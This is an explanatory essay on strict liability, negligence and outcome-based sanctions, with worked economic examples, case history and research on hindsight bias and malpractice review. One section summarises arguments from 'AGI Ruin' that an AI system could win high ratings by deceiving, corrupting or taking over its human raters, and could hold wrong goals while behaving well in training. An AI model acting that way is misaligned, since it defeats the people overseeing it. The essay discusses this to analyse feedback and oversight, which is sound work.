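# Strict liability and outcome-based penalties: can sanctions be anchored in real harm?

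## What does it mean to tie sanctions to harm?

Strict liability is a legal rule under which the person or firm that causes a harm must pay for it, however careful it was. It is one of several arrangements in which a penalty or payment depends on what happened rather than on someone's judgment of the conduct. Other examples are fines that grow with the amount of damage and contracts that pay a supplier only for results. Lawyers and economists have mostly studied these arrangements as ways to compensate victims and prevent accidents. Such arrangements also bear on a claim from the debate on AI risk, that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values, because feedback on values comes from evaluators who can be wrong or deceived. An evaluator is anyone whose judgment decides a reward or sanction, such as a judge, a juror, a safety inspector, or a person who rates an AI system's answers.

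### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from tort law, which lets people who have suffered harm sue those who caused it. Under its most common rule, negligence, the injurer pays only if their care fell below a standard set by the court. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone. Whoever sues must show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law recognises.

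Under strict liability, the victim has to prove the injury and its cause, but not that the defendant breached a duty of care. Someone who keeps a wild animal as a pet, for example, is liable when it mauls a visitor, even if the cage was a good one.

A court that finds for the victim normally awards compensatory damages, which aim to make up for the loss. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a garden wall owes its owner $3,000. For especially bad behaviour, the court may add punitive damages. A man who punches a bystander in the face may owe the dental bill and a further sum as punishment. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages are meant for deterrence and retribution, and it struck down as excessive an award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. Punitive damages reintroduce an evaluator's judgment, since a jury cannot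 set them without judging how badly the defendant behaved.

More broadly, a sanction is harm-based if it is imposed only when harm occurs, and act-based if it penalises conduct whether or not harm follows. A landlord who keeps part of a deposit because of a burn in the carpet is imposing a harm-based sanction. A fee for smoking indoors is act-based, because the tenant owes it even if the carpet is undamaged. Negligence does not fit neatly into either category, because the injurer pays only if harm occurs and its conduct is judged careless.

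Last, an outcome-based contract makes payment depend on measured results rather than on work done. For example, a lawyer who takes a case on a no-win, no-fee basis earns nothing if the client loses, however many hours the lawyer worked.

### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

The timing of a sanction determines what someone must know to impose it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, classifies legal controls by their timing, their form (physical prevention, money or prison), and whether a private party or the state initiates them. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) sets out this scheme, and *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) applies it to the main areas of law. Four familiar instruments fit into this scheme as follows.

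| Instrument | When it applies | What somebody has to establish | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, such as an inspection before a restaurant may open | Before the act | That the activity will probably be safe | A public authority |
| Speeding fine | After the act, whether or not anyone gets hurt | How fast the car was going | The police |
| Tort damages | After the harm | The harm and its cause; under negligence, also a lack of care | The victim |
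| Pay-by-results | After the result | Whether the agreed result came about | The parties to the contract |

Pay-by-results fits in Shavell's table, though it has no row there, because a reward is a negative sanction, as he notes in a footnote. A supplier who misses the target forgoes money once the outcome is known.

Shavell's main argument for waiting until harm occurs is that the person creating a risk may know more about it than the state does. In his example, somebody has left a live wire uncovered. Officials who don't know how often people walk there cannot set a sensible fine for exposing wires, but they can make the owner pay for injuries, and the owner, who knows the site, can work out what precautions are worth taking. Harm is also evidence that the conduct was dangerous. Similarly, officials can say with some confidence that a hotel should have sprinklers, but they seldom regulate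 how much wood it stores in the basement, because the right amount is hard to judge from outside. The argument reverses when the state knows more than the actor does. If officials have learned that an insecticide causes cancer and its users have not, the threat of paying for future cancers will not change what the users do, and a ban (or a warning, if it reaches them) will work better.

In ordinary accidents, the cost of judging cases, like information, favours tying sanctions to harm. Most dangerous behaviour harms nobody, so Shavell's rough guess is that a system that tried to judge all of it would face at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. Victims also tend to know who hurt them, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to come forward.

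Waiting for harm before imposing a penalty can weaken deterrence, though, as one of his examples shows. An act gives the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth its risk to others. The expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, deters the actor only if it at least equals the benefit. If the penalty applies only when harm occurs, it must therefore be at least 500 (10 percent of 500 is 50), and an actor with less than 500 to lose will go ahead. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself would stop anyone with assets of at least 50. Harm-based sanctions therefore require actors to have more assets than act-based ones do, and the difference grows as the harm becomes rarer and larger.

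### Where strict liability came from

Strict liability is older than the negligence rule. Early English law was mainly concerned with making injurers pay for their victims' losses and gave little weight to fault, according to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*. American courts followed that approach until the nineteenth century, when they made negligence the usual basis of liability but kept strict liability for a few cases, such as harm by wild animals.

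The modern doctrine of strict liability goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in July 1868. John Rylands had hired a contractor to build a reservoir for his steam-powered textile mill, on a site above disused mine shafts loosely filled with soil. In 1860 the water broke through the shafts and flooded the coal mine of his neighbour, Thomas Fletcher, who had to abandon it for good. Rylands had taken no personal part in the works. The engineer and the contractor had been careless, but the law of the time did not make an employer liable for an independent contractor (Shugerman 2000, *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*). Fletcher lost at trial but won on appeal, and the House of Lords upheld the appeal judgment. Lord Cranworth stated the rule most plainly, saying that a person who accumulates on his land something that may do damage if it escapes is responsible for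 that damage, "however careful he may have been".

Even this rule left room for judgment. Lord Cairns limited it to "non-natural" uses of land, so someone has to decide which uses are natural. The appeal judges also allowed that an owner might not be liable if the victim was at fault or the escape resulted from an act of God.

American courts split over *Rylands*. Massachusetts adopted the rule within two months. New York rejected it in 1873, in a case where a steam boiler had exploded through no negligence of its owner, reasoning that industrial progress requires people to give up some rights. Shugerman counted the decisions and found that between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s, fifteen states and the District of Columbia firmly accepted *Rylands*, nine more leaned towards it, five wavered and only three consistently rejected it. Historians had long taken the New York view as typical.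 He attributes the shift towards acceptance mainly to a series of dam failures. The worst was at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889, when a badly built dam at a lake resort for the wealthy gave way and about 2,000 people died. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania all reversed their opposition in the following decade.

Before the 1910s, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer was negligent, and could still lose if he had known of the danger when he took the job, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had been careless. Price Fishback, an economic historian at the University of Arizona, reports that only about half the families in samples of fatal accidents received anything, on average around a year's income. Workers' compensation replaced this system with payments regardless of fault. Forty-three states adopted it between 1911 and 1921 (Fishback and Kantor,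 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). In *The political economy of workers' compensation in the early twentieth century*, Fishback calls it "a form of strict liability". The qualifier "a form of" is fair because the employer replaces at most about two-thirds of lost wages and does not pay for the whole harm.

Courts extended strict liability to defective products in the 1960s. William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when the piece of wood he was turning flew out and struck him on the forehead. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), the Supreme Court of California upheld a $65,000 verdict against the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it sells an article, knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The court said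 the rule was meant to put the cost of such injuries on manufacturers instead of on people "powerless to protect themselves". By the mid-1970s most states had adopted the same or a very similar rule.

That rule still requires a defect. Greenman's experts testified that the machine's set screws were too weak and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The same testimony would have proved negligence equally well. Strict product liability does not require the victim to show what went on inside the factory, but when the complaint is about design, a court may still compare the product with alternatives the firm could have made.

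Strict liability now covers defective products across most of the United States, and every state has a workers' compensation programme, though railway workers remain under a version of the negligence rule. The *Rylands* doctrine has fared less well outside America. Teaching material from Oxford University Press reports the view that it has little practical significance in England, where nuisance and negligence have expanded and statutes now govern much liability for hazardous activities. Australia's High Court absorbed the doctrine into negligence in 1994.

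### Why the question matters for AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) would kill everyone by default. The essay is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Three of its points concern feedback.

Point 21 contrasts beliefs with goals. Questions about what the world is like have close to a single set of right answers. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and when they fail, "reality hits back". In machine learning, a procedure called gradient descent does this mechanically by measuring the error and adjusting the system's internal settings to reduce it. Yudkowsky argues that goals have no comparable anchor. Many different sets of goals are coherent, and a system can hold the wrong set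 while behaving well on every case its trainers test. No prediction fails, so nothing corrects the goals. His example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors strictly for reproductive success, but once their intelligence became general, their descendants reached the Moon and invented contraception.

Points 18 and 20 concern the people who supply the feedback. When humans rate an AI system's outputs, a high rating does not guarantee that the output was good, because the system can also earn one by deceiving the raters, corrupting them or taking over the rating process. Even honest raters make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns to predict their ratings accurately also learns which bad outputs they will rate highly.

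Points 18 and 20 are objections to the evaluators. Point 21 is a separate objection that would hold even if every rating were correct, because correct ratings on a limited range of cases still fit more than one set of goals. A better source of feedback might therefore answer points 18 and 20 without resolving point 21.

### From the event to the sanction

Harm-based sanctions may answer the complaint about evaluators. An inspector who rates the safety of a reservoir is in much the same position as a person who rates an AI system's answers, and a persuasive owner may convince the inspector that the reservoir is safe. But if it floods a neighbour's mine, persuasion cannot undo the flood. The proposal to be tested is that a sanction triggered by harm depends less on evaluators than a sanction for conduct does.

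It can only be a claim of degree. A flood does not send anyone a bill, and between the event and the payment stand several steps, most of which need people to carry them out:

1. Harm occurs. Often it does not, and a reckless owner may go for years without one.
2. Somebody notices it. Fletcher could hardly overlook a flooded mine, but a pollutant in a lake may escape attention.
3. Somebody traces it to its cause. A court will want to know that the injury would not have happened but for what the defendant did, and that the connection was reasonably direct. Shavell mentions cancers after a nuclear leak, which have too many other possible causes to assign with confidence.
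4. Somebody puts a value on it. Repairs come with an invoice. Pain and suffering do not.
5. The injurer pays. Rylands was rich. The owner of a cinema where a fire kills a large part of the audience will probably not have enough.

Losses at each step between a harm and its penalty multiply. If people notice half of all harms and trace half of those to the injurer, an injurer who thinks ahead faces an expected penalty of a quarter of what the law prescribes, before any dispute over its size. It is sensible to examine the proposal in the order of these steps, considering how often each one fails and how much it relies on an evaluator's judgment.

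## Why might strict liability improve precautions that courts cannot see?

Assuming for now that every step between a harm and its penalty works, both strict liability and negligence can make firms careful. But a negligence rule affects only the conduct that a court can examine, whereas strict liability also gives a firm a reason to take precautions that nobody outside it will see.

### The same care under either rule

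The argument rests on a small model of accidents. An injurer spends an amount x on precautions each time it engages in a risky activity, and economists call this its care level. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, though each further sum spent on care lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The expected harm is therefore p(x)h, and the full cost to society each time is

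x + p(x)h.

Let x* be the care level that minimizes this total. Taking more care than x* would usually make accidents rarer, but the extra care would cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its own care and for the harm from any accident. Its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, so an injurer that minimizes its expected cost chooses x*.

Negligence also leads the injurer to spend x* if the court sets the standard of care at x*. An injurer that spends x* owes nothing after an accident, so its whole cost is x*, and spending more would gain it nothing. If it spends less, it is liable, and its expected cost becomes x + p(x)h. That is at least x* + p(x*)h, the smallest value the total can take, and therefore at least x*. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the first proof of these results to Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic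 Theory of Liability*.

Suppose an accident involving a road haulage firm would cause 100,000 in harm. Without care, the probability of an accident is 0.4 percent per trip, so the expected harm is 400. Care, such as checking the brakes and the load, costs 100 and halves the probability, which reduces the expected harm to 200. A careful trip therefore costs society 300 and a careless one 400. Under strict liability, the firm bears these full costs, so it takes care. Under negligence, it bears 400 if it is careless and only the 100 spent on care if it is careful, so it also takes care.

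### How many trips to make

The rules part company once the haulier can also choose how often to drive. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated the care level from the activity level, which is how often an actor engages in the risky activity. If z trips bring the haulier a total benefit of b(z), and each further trip is worth less than the last, society's net gain is

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

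The net social benefit of the trips is greatest when the last trip is worth exactly x* + p(x*)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, or 300 in the example. A strictly liable haulier bears that cost on every trip, so it stops at the right point. Under negligence, a careful haulier bears only x*, or 100, because it is not liable for accidents that happen despite its care. It therefore keeps adding trips until the last one is worth only 100.

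Suppose a trip is worth 220 to the haulier. Under negligence, the haulier gains 120 by making it, but other people bear expected harm of 200, so society loses 80. Under strict liability, the trip would cost the haulier 300, so the haulier would not make it.

The same thing happens through prices in a competitive market. Taxi drivers who take due care and owe nothing for accidents set fares that leave out the harm to pedestrians, so passengers take too many rides. The problem can disappear when the victims are the firm's own customers. Shavell finds that under a negligence rule, diners who know the risk of food poisoning count it as part of the price of a meal and buy the right number of meals. If they misjudge the risk, they buy too many or too few, whereas under strict liability the restaurant's prices already include it.

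Courts can rarely judge whether a trip was worth making, because they would have to know what it was worth to the haulier and, to judge a whole pattern of driving, how many other trips the haulier had made. Shavell (2002) notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that courts sometimes can make this judgment. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by leading scholars, describes one such clear case, in which merely driving down a narrow, icy mountain road may be negligent unless the route is very useful.

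A court could partly remedy this by demanding more care than would otherwise be worth its cost, which would make each trip more expensive and so discourage some of them. The state could also tax trips. A tax of 200 would stop the haulier from making the trip worth 220, but it would not improve the haulier's driving, because the haulier would owe the same 200 however it drove.

### Precautions that leave no evidence

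Courts leave more than the number of trips out of the standard of care, and Shavell's 1980 reasoning applies equally to the other omissions. Suppose the haulier can assign its most patient driver to its most awkward route. This costs 30 and cuts expected harm by a further 80, from 200 to 120. After an accident, no court could work out which other drivers were available that day and how well each would have driven.

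| What the haulier does | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Cost to society, and to a strictly liable haulier | Cost to the haulier under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Visible care | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Visible care and the unseen precaution | 130 | 120 | 250 | 130 |

A strictly liable haulier saves 50 by choosing its driver carefully. Under negligence, the same choice costs it 30 and saves it nothing, because its visible care already protects it from liability.

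Courts can miss a precaution in several ways, according to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018). They may be unable to observe it, for example how often a driver checks the mirrors. They may not know that it exists, for example a new test that would have warned a blasting firm of danger. Or they may know too little about its costs and benefits to say what the injurer should have done, which is often true of a driver's choice of route. A construction firm might keep an old crane because it expects victims to have trouble proving that it needed a new one. Negligence also gives a firm too little reason to look for safer methods if courts do not ask how much it spends on looking.

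Courts can also find a careful firm negligent by mistake. A firm that fears this may leave a margin for error by taking more care than is worthwhile.

Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. (Shavell mentions only the size of the harm, but he sets causation aside in a footnote.) The haulier can work out the rest from what it knows about its drivers and routes. Oliver Wendell Holmes made much the same point about *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1881. He wrote that because a trial can inquire only so closely into what happened, it may be safest to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

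This advantage is real but depends on two conditions. First, the haulier must have some idea that the precaution works. A firm will not act on a danger it has never suspected, although liability gives it a reason to investigate dangers it does suspect. Second, liability must not depend on the firm's conduct, but in a product claim like Greenman's it still partly does.

### Victims can prevent accidents too

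If victims can also reduce the risk, plain strict liability gives them no financial reason to be careful, because it compensates them fully. Shavell's 2002 text gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. Care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2. The probability of an accident is 15 percent if neither takes care, 12 percent if only the victim does, 10 percent if only the injurer does, and 6 percent if both do. Expected losses plus the costs of care come to 15, 14, 13 and 11 respectively, so it is best for both to take care. Under plain strict liability only the injurer does, and the total is 13.

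The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims bear their own losses if they took less care than the court requires. In the example, a victim facing a careful injurer will spend 2 to avoid an expected loss of 10. An injurer facing careful victims remains liable and will spend 3 to cut its expected payments from 12 to 6. Both take care, and the total cost of care and expected harm falls to 11.

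The defence of contributory negligence reduces strict liability's advantage in information. How careful a cyclist should be depends partly on what drivers can do to avoid cyclists and how burdensome that is, so a court that sets a standard for one side generally has to consider the proper care of both. Shavell concludes that the main remaining advantage is that the court need not find out how careful the driver actually was. This is a significant concession for a sanction meant to depend less on evaluators, because the injurer can now escape payment by persuading a court that the victim was careless.

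Victims can also take precautions that courts cannot see, and they choose their own activity levels. Under strict liability with the defence, pedestrians who take enough care to satisfy a court recover their losses, so they have no financial reason to walk less, or to wear reflective clothing if courts don't ask about it. Negligence gives them a financial reason to do both, because they bear the losses that careful drivers cause. Shavell described the choice between the two rules as one "between the lesser of two evils".

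He also proved that no other liability rule based only on the victim's losses and each side's care can solve the problem. Suppose the expected harm from each encounter between a lorry and a cyclist is 200, and a rule makes the haulier pay the cyclist q on average. The haulier will make the right number of trips only if q is 200. But the cyclist bears the remaining 200 − q and will ride the right amount only if q is zero, so no value of q gives both of them the right incentive.

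The solution is to have damages paid to the state instead of the victim. If the haulier pays 200 to the state and the cyclist bears the loss, each faces the full expected harm. Shavell first raised this idea as a theoretical remark, then turned it into a proposal in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). He argues that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave the risks from self-driving cars unchanged, whereas strict liability with damages paid to the state would reduce them and be easy to administer. However, victims would have to rely on their own insurance, and without the prospect of damages they would have less reason to come forward.

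Shavell replied in 2018 that injurers' behaviour usually matters more than these problems with victims. A blasting firm chooses its staff, its explosives, where to place the charges and what warnings to give, while its neighbours can do little except keep away, and a court can judge fairly easily whether they did. People who risk death or serious injury also have a strong reason to be careful whatever compensation the law provides, though this argument fails when only property is at stake. He calls these arguments "empirical intuitions", a fair description because he supports them with examples rather than accident data.

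### Risk and insurance

The haulier in the example treats a 0.2 percent chance of losing 100,000 as equivalent to a certain cost of 200, but many small firms would pay well over 200 to avoid that chance. Strict liability leaves the risk with injurers, while negligence leaves it with victims whenever injurers are careful, so the better rule may depend on who can bear the risk more easily. Shavell shows that without insurance, damages for strictly liable injurers who dislike risk should be somewhat less than the harm, because relieving them of some risk is worth a small loss of care.

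Insurance removes most of this difficulty if the insurer can observe care. The insurer then charges a premium of p(x)h, the haulier again chooses the care level that minimises x + p(x)h, and nobody bears any risk. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover would leave the haulier no reason to take any. The haulier will then usually do best with a policy that covers only part of its liability, since this is cheaper and leaves it some incentive to be careful.

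Insurance can weaken the incentive to take unseen precautions, because an insurer may be no better than a court at seeing them. Suppose the haulier's premium does not depend on which driver it sends. With full cover, the haulier gains nothing from using the better driver to cut expected harm by 80. If the policy pays half of each claim, the haulier gains 40, so it is still worth spending 30 on that driver. If the policy pays three quarters, the haulier gains only 20, which is less than the driver costs. Strict liability therefore encourages hidden precautions only if the firm keeps enough of its own risk, or if its insurer can find out more than a court can.

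Insurers can find out more by inspecting a firm before anything goes wrong, although the firm may try to impress the inspector. They can also raise premiums or refuse further cover after successful claims, which again ties the firm's costs to the harm it has done.

Some governments have restricted liability insurance in response to the problem. The Soviet Union banned it, and some American jurisdictions do not allow insurance against punitive damages. Shavell argues that a general restriction would be a mistake. As long as injurers pay for the full harm, victims lose nothing when injurers insure, and a policy that suits the injurer already balances protection from risk against the loss of care. That conclusion would not hold for firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

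### Should common activities be exempt?

American courts do not apply strict liability to every dangerous activity. The current Restatement mainly requires that the activity be uncommon and that it create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving does not count as uncommon because a large part of the community does it. Even an activity carried out by a single company can count as common if it is pervasive, as with a network of gas pipes. Courts have treated crop irrigation, firework displays, the transport of hazardous substances and the operation of a dam as common, though they have sometimes decided the opposite about some of these. The haulier would therefore probably face only a negligence rule, even if it were carrying chemicals. Treating dams as common is odd, because dam failures did much to persuade American courts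 to accept *Rylands*.

Shavell accepts the first condition because strict liability can still reduce the risk from an activity that remains dangerous when people take reasonable care. He rejects the second because the haulier's calculation does not depend on how many other hauliers there are. If strict liability would make one firm choose its drivers better, it would do the same for each of a thousand similar firms, and exempting them because they are numerous would lose that benefit for all of them. This reasoning assumes that each firm's effect on its victims is independent of what the others do. He leaves out collisions between cars, where each driver may be both injurer and victim.

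Shavell's main example is cars that hit pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States in 2015, vehicle accidents killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists and injured about 115,000 people in the two groups. Drivers there are liable only if negligent, whereas in France and Germany they are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists who were not at fault. Shavell examined the law of many other countries and found none that exempts dangerous activities from strict liability because they are common. He traces the American exemption to the first Restatement of 1938, whose advisers appear to have invented it when writers on tort law paid little attention to preventing accidents.

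Drivers are an imperfect example, however. In his 2005 survey, Shavell himself suggested that the prospect of a lawsuit may do little to make people drive safely, because they already fear being hurt or prosecuted. Drivers have less fear of being hurt when the other party is on foot, so the two positions are compatible, but it is unclear how much safer strict liability would make the roads.

Many people defend the exemption by arguing that strict liability would discourage useful activities. Shavell replies that if an activity shrinks when its participants have to pay for the harm they cause, it was not worth doing on its former scale, as with the trip worth 220. This reply needs a correction when the activity also benefits outsiders. If a blasting job does harm of 5,000 and brings the community benefits of 1,000 for which nobody pays the firm, the right charge is 4,000. Strict liability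 alone would charge the firm 5,000, and negligence would charge it nothing. He proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy of 1,000. That would work, but an official would have to estimate the benefit, and the firm would have a reason to exaggerate it.

The law and economics scholars William Landes and Richard Posner defended the requirement on nearly the opposite ground. They presumed that people value common activities highly, so strict liability would hardly reduce them and would achieve little. Shavell answers that someone who values driving a great deal may still give up the least useful trips. Even if nobody drove less, strict liability could improve precautions that courts cannot see.

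A more practical objection is that strict liability may cost more to administer. Shavell reports estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive, and strict liability allows claims that would fail under negligence. But each case should be cheaper and easier to settle because nobody has to argue about fault, and there may be fewer accidents. It is unclear from theory which effect is larger.

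The last defence is moral. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued that strict liability suits risks that one side imposes on the other, as a blasting firm does on passers-by. He thought that people who expose each other to similar risks should pay only for negligence. Shavell tests this with farmers who burn off their fields and sometimes set fire to a neighbour's. In an example where each farmer loses 500 a year to such fires, each could spend 100 a year on a precaution that would prevent the fires he causes but leave no evidence. Strict liability would lead every farmer to take this precaution, which none would take under negligence, and would leave each better off by 400 a year even though the risks are reciprocal.

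## Is a court's finding of harm closer to reality than a judgment of conduct?

The example of the farmers assumes that a court can tell whose fire burned which field and what the crop was worth. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge how careful the farmer was, but someone still has to judge harm, cause and value, and may get them wrong. Strict liability therefore makes sanctions depend less on evaluators only if people judge these more accurately than they judge conduct.

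### What each rule asks people to judge

| Question for the court | Strict liability | Strict liability for a product's design | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the victim suffer a harm the law recognises? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant's activity or product cause it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the harm worth? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What precautions were worth taking? | No | Yes, as a question about the design | Yes |
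| What precautions did the defendant take? | No | Only those visible in the product | Yes |

American law usually answers the fourth question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, as Kamin and Rachlinski explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) times the loss the injury would cause (L). The haulier who skips a brake check that costs 100 and would prevent 200 of expected harm is therefore negligent.

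In product cases, courts make the same calculation when they decide whether a design is defective. They don't need it for a bottle with a hairline crack, which is defective because it differs from the maker's own plan, whatever the court thinks is reasonable. A complaint about design is harder because every unit came out as the maker intended, so the court needs some other standard. Under the Restatement's volume on products, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose a guard would add 20 to the cost of a table saw and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an injury costing 30,000. The guard prevents 30 of expected harm for 20, so the saw without it is defective. If the guard costs 40, the saw is not defective, and a carpenter who loses a finger to it gets no compensation.

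That calculation again uses B, P and L. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but that is also a judgment about what is reasonable.

Shavell points out that if courts applied the negligence rule perfectly, every injurer would take due care and no court would find anyone liable. Under strict liability, even a perfectly careful injurer has to pay after an accident, so someone has to trace the harm to its cause and put a monetary value on it every time.

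### Judging conduct after the accident

A negligence court must estimate how likely an accident looked beforehand, even though it knows the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people can do this. In their scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it through the winter, when ice or a loose boat might lodge under it and flood the riverbank. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator is worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent.

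Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to one version of the story on a half-hour tape with slides. Twenty-five heard it as a planning hearing held before any flood. The other 51 heard the same witnesses at a trial, after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the water had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it made its decision. In the planning hearing, 24 percent would have hired the operator. At the trial, 57 percent held the city liable for not hiring one.

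About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how things might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 percent of those who heard it found the city liable, against 58 percent of the rest. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports more promising results from an instruction to jurors, so the problem may be fixable.

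The experiment has limits, most of which Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The students decided alone instead of deliberating, nobody told the trial group that the bakery had the burden of proof, and people may treat a trial as an invitation to blame someone. The experiment also doesn't show which group was wrong, since people may underrate a disaster that has not happened yet. But under a negligence rule, jurors are supposed to judge the city by how things looked at the time, and most of the trial group condemned a choice that three quarters of the planning group had made.

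Kamin and Rachlinski's own figures do not support their expectation that defendants will spend too much on safety. If the yearly chance of a flood is 5 percent, a court that blamed the city every time would cost it $50,000 a year on average, half the price of the operator. The city would do better to go without an operator and pay for the floods, as it would under strict liability. Overspending is more likely when a small extra precaution would satisfy the court and free the firm from paying for accidents that happen anyway. Suppose courts, with hindsight, think the haulier should have fitted a device that costs 50 and cuts expected harm only from 200 to 190. Fitting it would free the haulier from expected liability of 200, so the haulier will spend 50 to prevent 10 of harm.

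Strict liability avoids the problem because nobody has to estimate after the flood how likely it was. The bakery recovers its loss, and the city estimates the chance of a flood when it has to decide about the operator, before the winter.

Hindsight makes an outcome look more probable than it was. A related error, outcome bias, appears even when everybody knows the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a list of medical decisions, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Over all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Near the end, Baron and Hershey asked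 eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so another experiment used gambles decided by a roulette wheel. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. People who played safe also received lower ratings when it emerged that the gamble would have won. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and confirmed that outcomes affect how people rate a decision.

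Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. Most courts are in that position. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes courts as inconsistent in recognising the relevance of such evidence. A negligence verdict therefore already reflects both the defendant's conduct and its outcome, in proportions that nobody controls.

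### Doctors' opinions of injury and fault

Evidence that people misjudge conduct does not prove that they judge harm better. Research on medical malpractice can compare the two because the same doctors reviewed the same files for both. The cases arose under negligence law, so they show how well people judge conduct and harm, but not how a strict liability system would perform.

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports the first results of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts picked out 7,817 suspicious files, and doctors read 7,743 of them. The doctors first looked for an "adverse event", meaning an injury caused by treatment rather than disease that prolonged the patient's stay or left a disability at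 discharge. Then they judged whether the care had fallen below the expected standard. A patient who reacts badly to a drug the first time they take it has suffered an adverse event. If the patient's allergy was already known, giving the drug was also negligent.

Finding an adverse event answers the first two questions in the table, harm and cause, while finding negligence answers the questions about precautions. When a second team reread the files from two hospitals, the two teams agreed in 89 percent of cases about adverse events and 93 percent about negligence. The negligence figure is high partly because negligence is rare, and two reviewers who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by setting the agreement expected by chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Kappa was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence. It tends to be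 low for rare findings, so part of the gap may reflect how seldom the doctors found negligence.

The reviewers knew how each patient had fared, so outcome bias may have affected their judgments. They attributed 22 percent of the injuries that healed within a month to negligence, compared with 51 percent of the deaths. Worse care may well kill more often, but the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in students would produce a similar pattern even if the care had been the same.

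The gap was smaller in a later review of malpractice claims. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), doctors read 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each. In a sample of 148 claims that two doctors read, kappa was 0.78 on whether there had been an injury and 0.63 on whether medical error had caused it. Kappa for error ranged from 0.80 in surgical cases to 0.42 for missed or late diagnoses, where reviewers had to decide when a doctor should have suspected a disease such as cancer, a harder judgment than recognizing a surgical mistake.

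Studdert and colleagues then compared the reviewers' opinions with what the claimants had received.

| Reviewers' opinion | Claims | Share that received payment |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 37 | 16% |
| Injury, but no error | 515 | 28% |
| Injury due to error | 889 | 73% |

The legal process reached the result the reviewers thought right in 73 percent of claims. Nearly all its apparent mistakes were about whether a medical error had occurred. In 16 percent of claims, a patient injured by an error got nothing, and in 10 percent, someone was paid although there had been no error. Only 0.4 percent of claims led to payment without any injury. This gives some support to the idea that harm is harder to fake than good conduct, although claims without an injury were rare, presumably because few lawyers would take one on.

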